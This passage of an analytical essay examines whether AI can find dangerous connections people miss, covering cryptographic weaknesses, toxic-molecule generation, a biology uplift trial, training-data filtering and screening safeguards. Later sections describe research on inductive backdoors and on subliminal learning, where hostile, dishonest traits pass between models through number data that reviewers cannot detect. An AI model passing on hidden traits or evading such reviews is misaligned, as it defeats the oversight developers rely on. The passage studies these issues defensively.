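Garrity's figures also suggest that other people are finding the same flaws. Of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, 1,654 are marked as duplicates, which he attributes to findings that waited so long that someone else reported them first. If honest researchers keep rediscovering these flaws, criminals can probably find them too. Announcing a flaw also creates a risk. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents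 can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves users less time to install the repair.

So far, though, Garrity has found evidence of attackers using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about attackers who search for flaws themselves. Anthropic reported these flaws to defenders, and a flaw that a criminal found first would be on Garrity's list only if Anthropic had also found it.

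### Weaknesses in ciphers

Encryption seemed to be an exception to this, because a good cipher hides a pattern that neither people nor machines can find. Until recently, no known AI result contradicted that claim.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that researchers had developed using the model Mythos Preview. Neither affected a system in use. One targeted a deliberately weakened version of AES, the standard secret-key cipher, and the other targeted HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Anthropic says the model took 60 hours to improve on the best known attack, effectively halving the length of HAWK's keys.

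Halving a key reduces security by far more than half. An attack that needed 2¹²⁸ steps would need only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that the designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The post adds that the attack extends existing tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Experts had looked for such weaknesses and missed this one, so the result is some evidence of a gap in detection. But few of them may have spent 60 uninterrupted hours trying to combine those tools.

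In a more serious disclosure on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, which was urging organisations to replace older encryption. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, so developers could not fix them by patching a single program.

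The companies have not named the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. These public-key systems let two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, which an ordinary cipher such as AES then uses to scramble their messages. An eavesdropper who could break the key agreement could read the messages without breaking the cipher.

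AI systems therefore seem to have helped find a serious weakness in cryptography that is in use, although nobody outside a small group can check how serious it is. US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the weakness to read a protected message. It is also unknown how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did.

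If the details confirm Prince's warning, this would be the best evidence yet of a gap in detection. Mathematicians have been trying to break RSA since the 1970s, so a lack of time or interest could hardly explain why they missed the weakness. It would also meet the standard that the enzyme search did not, because many experts had looked for the answer and nobody is known to have found it.

Nobody can yet say how much more work an attacker would need to exploit this weakness, but once that work is complete, defenders cannot undo all the damage. According to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and stronger encryption will not protect messages they have already collected. Announcing the weakness is also an information hazard, because other researchers now know that a search like this can succeed.

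The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist future quantum computers. The two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, and The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that US government agencies have until 2030. But Anthropic had announced days earlier that another unreleased model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell who reviewed that work, said an attack using it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power.

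### Forty thousand toxic candidates

In chemistry, a finding of this kind is much further from causing harm. The standard example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's researchers had a drug-discovery model propose toxic molecules instead of medicines.

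Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that the model proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours that it predicted would be highly toxic. Many were new. Some were existing chemical weapons that the researchers said were not in the training data, which suggests that the model had learned something real about toxicity.

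Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so the model's precision, the share of them that are actually poisonous, is unknown. Some may be harmless, and others may be impossible to make or may fall apart too quickly to be useful. The model proposed almost two candidates a second, while a chemist might need weeks to make and test one.

Critics concluded that the exercise revealed little about the practical danger. Thinking of a poison had never been the main obstacle to getting a chemical weapon, because the published literature already describes terrible ones. The hard parts are making enough of the poison, surviving the process and getting it to the victims. Finding a candidate is a small share of the work, so by Amdahl's law, speeding it up saves little overall.

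Urbina and colleagues accepted that they had left out the laboratory work, but thought making a molecule might be a smaller step than people assume. They had needed only a few hours and tools that many companies own. Their strongest point was that they had worked on drug discovery for years without thinking about misuse.

Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway is the main historical test of the critics' argument, and it supports most of that argument. The cult had trained chemists and a great deal of money, and it chose a weapon that was already known. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far less harm than the cult had hoped to cause. A longer list of candidate poisons would not have helped it. The case also shows that the obstacles that remain after choosing a poison do not stop everyone.

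### A trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps people with laboratory work in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of standard laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and the language models of the time, and the other could use the internet but not the models. The researchers had published their plan in advance. Earlier studies of this kind had included ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

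In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. The measured uplift was slightly negative, at minus 1.4 percentage points.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so AI might have lowered the completion rate by nine points or raised it by six. A six-point rise would almost double it. Some results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes no benefit.

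The result is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent biologist within weeks. It also shows that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into success in the lab. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which nobody has publicly tested in a similar trial.

### Known weapons and novel ones

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. A model reaches the first threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use an existing kind of weapon. It reaches the second if it could help more capable groups, such as teams that include experts, produce a new weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

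The first part of this judgement is compatible with the trial's results. Opus 5.5 appeared about a year after the trial. Anthropic was also judging what a model could contribute to a determined attacker, while the trial measured what volunteers did in a limited time. The company has to make such judgements before anyone can run a trial, and may reasonably prefer to be too cautious. Its conclusion about known weapons therefore supports stricter safeguards but doesn't measure uplift.

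The threshold for novel weapons is the one that bears on whether AI can find dangerous connections that people cannot. With a known weapon, somebody has already found the connection between a substance or organism and its effect. A model that explains it to a beginner saves time and effort, and the danger depends on how many more people can then follow the instructions. A novel weapon would require someone to find a connection that is not in any textbook, and such a discovery would turn the premise that an unknown, cheap means of mass harm exists into a practical concern.

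A trial with novices does not test whether a model's discoveries could lead to harm. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues were repeating work that biologists already knew how to do, so neither they nor the models had to discover anything. Novices would also probably be unable to carry out a new idea from a model, whereas a skilled team might need only the idea. A model could therefore provide no uplift to beginners and a great deal to experts.

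A new idea in biology also takes more work than a known one. Nobody has shown that it will succeed, so there are no reliable instructions and no earlier results to check against when an experiment fails. The enzyme system that Claude helped find is a harmless example, since its function is still unknown. Limits on access to biological data may keep a model from finding some connections at all.

### Is hands-on skill a barrier?

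People who doubt that AI will soon lead to biological weapons often point to the importance of hands-on skill. Experienced biologists know many things that they have never written down, such as how a healthy culture looks or when a small delay will ruin a day's work. A language model trained on text would not have learned these things. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation, makes the historical case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes and found that even well-funded teams struggled to reproduce each other's work. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons, which caused no known deaths, fit the same pattern.

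Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of this kind of knowledge, and that people can put much of it into words. If so, models can learn it and pass it on. *Virology Capabilities Test*, by Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025), gives this view some support. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems and are hard to answer from published sources. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

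The trial with novices tested whether they could carry out an experiment, which is a different skill from knowing why one failed. Most participants did not finish, even though they had access to models that did well on written tests. This supports the view that hands-on skill is a real barrier for beginners. But the past failures of weapons programmes are weaker evidence than they look, because those teams had no adviser that could answer questions at any hour, and some failed through secrecy or bad management.

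The argument is also weaker for novel weapons, the threshold that matters most here, because groups that could attempt one would include people who already have the necessary skills. Their barrier would be the time, cost and uncertainty of the experiments. A model might reduce these by suggesting better experiments, but it could not remove them.

A larger trial with current models could settle much of the disagreement about beginners. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part in 2025, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent. Giving participants several months instead of weeks would show whether the models only help people learn faster or help them finish work they would otherwise have abandoned.

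To study the risk from novel weapons, researchers would need to test experts on a harmless substitute problem. They could give experienced teams a biological question with no published answer, such as how to make a useful enzyme tolerate heat, and allow half the teams to use the best available models. Each team would have to produce something that works in the laboratory and record how long it spent finding ideas, running experiments and dealing with failures. If the teams with AI had better ideas but finished no sooner, the laboratory work would be the main barrier. If they finished much sooner, or succeeded when all the others failed, the need for hands-on skill would offer little protection against people who already have it.

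## Whether safeguards can cover connections nobody has recognised

Most safeguards against AI misuse start from a list of known dangers, so they do not cover connections that nobody has found. Developers remove certain subjects from training data, block requests about certain weapons, and test models against thresholds for harms that experts have already described.

Governments faced this problem before language models existed. In the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much of a nuclear weapon's design an outsider could work out from public sources.

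### A weapon design from open sources

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. The name referred to the unknown next country that might build a bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a working weapon without secret information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The staff who oversaw them communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression (National Security Archive, 2025).

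Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built it, but James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them its explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

This was a gap in effort, and three person-years is little effort for a government. Most people would have found the task much harder. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the wartime designers had not known. The design was also cheap compared with the facilities needed to make a bomb. The project's report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them.

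The laboratory gave the physicists security clearances before they started because, under American law, anything they worked out about weapon design would be secret as soon as they thought of it. When officials later released the report, they blacked out its list of the works the physicists had read. Although the works were public, the list would have saved a reader much of the effort of finding the useful ones.

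### Secrets made of public facts

In 1979, the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The US government asked a court to block the article, arguing that it could censor even public information if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

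Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government. He found ideas in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources, and thought Morland had needed skill to tell relevant information from irrelevant. Warren compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work.

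The ban lasted only months. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper printed a second letter, by a member of the public, the government gave up. Morland's article appeared that November, about eight months after the ruling. By suing, the government had also shown foreign weapons programmes that the article was worth reading.

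In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal an "association or relationship" that none reveals alone. For example, an order for two hundred cold-weather sleeping bags, a regiment's leave calendar and a ferry booking might each be harmless, but someone with all three could guess where the regiment is going and when.

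This rule comes closer than most to covering hidden connections, but it still depends on somebody noticing them, because the official who classifies the collection must be able to identify or describe the damage its release would do. Nobody could check every combination in advance, since even 30 documents form more than a billion groups of two or more (2³⁰ − 31). The order also applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most scientific papers.

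### Facts that a model can work out

AI developers face a similar problem when they remove dangerous facts from training data. They can delete every document that states a fact and still leave others from which a model could infer it. Inferring a fact this way, from information scattered through the training data, is called out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do it.

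In their best-known experiment, the researchers invented labels for five large cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 short examples, such as one giving the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually settles which is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not just pick a near neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances so that it could not match them with figures it had memorised.

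After training, the researchers asked the model which city the label stood for, without showing it any of the examples or letting it reason in writing first. It named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from a list whose other foods came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent, although no training example had mentioned food.

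The other four tasks used coins and arithmetic:

| Task | What each example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance from an unnamed city to a known one | The city | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, though better than chance |
| Functions | An input and output of a named rule, such as x + 14 | The rule | Wrote most of the simple rules correctly, but struggled with more complex ones |
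| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, though better than chance |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

The coin task is a good test of whether a model combined many examples, because nobody can estimate a coin's bias from one flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models rarely gave the right bias directly, but the researchers could use the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers to tell which coin 22 of the 24 copies had been trained on.

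The model did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them, though the researchers did not let it reason in writing there either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks it attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way, because real training data contains many irrelevant documents and real secrets are more complicated than a city's name. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so their failures are weaker evidence about what current systems can do than their successes are.

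Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, which always answers in German, but struggled with the other two. After seeing replies with mostly words that begin with vowels, it became less likely to name the chatbot that talks that way.

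Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans studied something very close to Swanson's A-B-C pattern in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. The models usually managed to combine the two facts when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance otherwise. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that newer models could often chain two real facts, and sometimes three, without written reasoning. Real facts are an easier test, because the answer may have appeared in the model's training data.

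In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single detail was enough to identify him, yet the trained model began to answer questions as if it were Hitler. A reviewer filtering the data one detail at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them.

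A filter can also fail because the same fact can be inferred from any one of several sets of clues. If there are 12 such sets and the filter has an independent 90 percent chance of breaking up each one, the chance that at least one survives is 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²). The filter's designer also has to know the fact to look for the clues.

### What filtering achieves

Filtering still works well for its intended purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents and a small classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated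 subjects.

The filtering was also hard to undo. Safety training usually stops a model from revealing knowledge without removing it, and anyone who can download the model can reverse that training fairly easily. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Anthropic reported a smaller effect in 2025, when filtering cut a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons of mass destruction by a third.

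These tests measured knowledge of established facts. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on filtered data could infer what they had removed. They found that it could use the removed material when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model with web search can recover much of what a filter took out.

Removing a whole subject from a model's training data protects against unknown dangers better than removing individual facts. A model that has read no virology will probably not discover anything new about viruses, even if nobody knows what there is to find. But that model would also be useless to a vaccine researcher. Filtering by subject also fails when a dangerous connection is between two subjects that nobody considers dangerous. If a link like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's were harmful, a developer would have had to remove the literature on diet or on circulation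 to prevent a model from finding it.

### Screening requests and vetting users

Developers also check requests and replies while people use a model. The best published results are again for known dangers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into answering forbidden questions from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The share of ordinary requests the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

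A screen of this kind can recognise a forbidden subject, but a harmful search can also consist of steps that each look harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better screens would solve this. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, and they conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters. Developers have mostly responded by checking who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI already limit some cyber capabilities to vetted users.

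The US government adopted a similar approach in June 2026 through an executive order that lets it examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release and gives "trusted partners" early access (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a secret test of their cyber capabilities.

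A test of general ability has an advantage over a list, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will score well even if nobody knows which flaws it will find next. But this test covers only cyber capabilities, so the order's threshold would not apply to a model that is unremarkable at hacking but could find a dangerous connection in chemistry.

Vetting also fails when the danger comes from someone who has passed it. The FBI concluded that a US Army laboratory scientist with a security clearance sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Even so, the case is a reason to keep records of what trusted users do. Vetting also cannot control who uses models that anyone can download.

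Another proposal is to limit bulk use. Lermen and colleagues, who linked anonymous accounts to names, suggest that websites restrict mass downloads of their users' posts. If a site let each visitor read 200 profiles a day, collecting the 89,000 in their largest test would take 445 days. Someone with a hundred accounts could do it in less than five days, so the site would also have to detect accounts that work together. A limit also wouldn't protect a person whose stalker needs only one profile.

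Limits on bulk use also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems would have stood out as extreme under any system that counted requests. Biologists could apply for an exemption, but an official would have to decide whether an open-ended search for something "interesting" was safe without knowing what it would find.

### Graded access to biological data

Some researchers would rather restrict the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a February 2026 article in *Science* by a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, proposes a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. Controls would increase for the small share that could teach a model how a virus's genes affect traits such as how easily it spreads, and researchers would need approval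 to use the most sensitive data.

Some evidence suggests that missing data limits what a biological model can do. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, performed poorly on viruses that infect animals and plants after its developers left those viruses out of the training data. But other developers can still train on the same data while it is free to download, which is the main argument for restricting access to the data itself.

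Of the safeguards that restrict information, this one probably does the most to cover unrecognised connections. Officials would have to know which kind of measurement could be dangerous, but not what anyone might infer from it. The approach also suits biology because new measurements are often expensive, and a model could not work out the results of an experiment it had no data about, however well it reasoned.

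Supporters of open science object that the same data helps people respond to outbreaks. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began designing vaccines within days. An approval process might have delayed them. It could also favour rich universities, which have staff to handle applications, over laboratories in the countries where many outbreaks begin. Several scientists have already accused GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus genomes that requires users to register, of cutting off their access without good reason.

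Controls would work best on data that researchers have not yet released, because nobody can recall data that thousands of people have already copied. Narrow restrictions on new data seem justified if reviewers answer requests quickly and can suspend the rules in an emergency, but broad restrictions would slow the people most likely to notice a danger first.

### Numbers that carry a preference

If safeguards cannot stop a model from finding something, people might still catch it by reading what the model produces. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, is the clearest evidence that careful reading can fail. It concerns traits that pass from one model to another, and the main experiment worked like this:

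1. The researchers told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. This was the "teacher".
2. They had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these replies.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The model chose owls 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

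Worse traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which also made it hostile and dishonest in general. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers almost 10 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers and other models both searched the data for signs of the traits, but neither could reliably find them.

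The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student were different kinds of model. A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. Its outputs change by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. A student that learns to copy those outputs changes its own parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is:

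d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a small step of training the student to copy the teacher's outputs never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Learning the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's preference for owls. If the student started with different parameters, the numbers would depend on those parameters differently, and the argument would no longer apply.

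This condition makes the finding less alarming. The numbers do not contain a code that any reader could break, and showing them to a model in a prompt did not pass on the preference. The model trained on them also acquired traits, not knowledge of a dangerous connection. But developers often train new models on the output of related older ones, so the condition is often met. Reading the data is not enough, so developers would be safer if they recorded which model produced each set of data and tested the new model's behaviour after training.

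### When checking is easier than finding

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. At a meeting in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. He reportedly said that finding those two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but his audience needed only to check the multiplication.

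In a formal proof, a mathematician or a model writes each step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check would be just as reliable if the proof were a million lines long and nobody could understand the mind or machine that found it. People would still have to make sure that the formal statement meant what they thought it meant.

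Proofs can protect against flaws that nobody has thought of. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, would always behave as its specification required. This ruled out every flaw that would violate the specification, whether or not anyone had thought of it. The work took about 20 person-years. But the proof assumed that the hardware worked as expected. It did not cover Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to steal data through the timing of a processor's operations, which other researchers revealed in 2018.

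Laboratory tests are slower but have the same advantage. A chemist can test whether a proposed catalyst works without following the model's reasoning.

These checks establish whether a claim is true, not whether it is dangerous. For example, a proof that a new method for factoring numbers works is equally valid whether a mathematician or a thief uses the method. Testing a suspected means of mass harm could itself be dangerous, and a positive result would be the information that people wanted to keep from spreading. The checks also offer no protection if a model's user keeps a finding private, because others then have no claim to check.

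### Which safeguards suit which gap

If AI mainly finds connections that people could also find with enough time and effort, most existing safeguards remain useful. Limits on bulk use restore part of the difficulty that used to protect people. Experts can find the same connections, so they can keep adding to the lists. Defenders can also run the same searches first, as software companies now do. Secrecy can at least delay misuse, although a delay like the eight months in the *Progressive* case would help only if somebody used it to prepare.

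If AI can find connections that people cannot, lists of dangerous connections become much less useful, because experts can only list the ones they recognise. Vetting users and restricting whole categories of data would still help, since neither depends on recognising a particular connection. Defenders could also use a capable model to look for dangerous connections and then check its findings themselves. They would need a model at least as good as the attacker's and would have to search in the right places, and whoever held the findings would have to keep them secret.

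If a model finds connections that people cannot understand, formal proofs, laboratory tests and restrictions on who can use the model would still work, but safeguards that depend on a human reviewer following its reasoning would fail. Developers could have a second model explain the first one's work. Subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another's output picks up traits that people cannot see in that data, happens mainly between models built from the same base model, which is a reason to choose a second model with different origins.

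Some defences work even when nobody has foreseen the danger. Good ventilation and respirators reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including new ones, and laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage to look for any virus that is becoming more common. Offline backups help a hospital recover its records after an attack through a previously unknown flaw. These measures cost money continually, though they may never be needed, and some help only after the first people have been harmed. They also do little for the anonymous writer, because an employer who has learned the writer's name can't be made to forget it.
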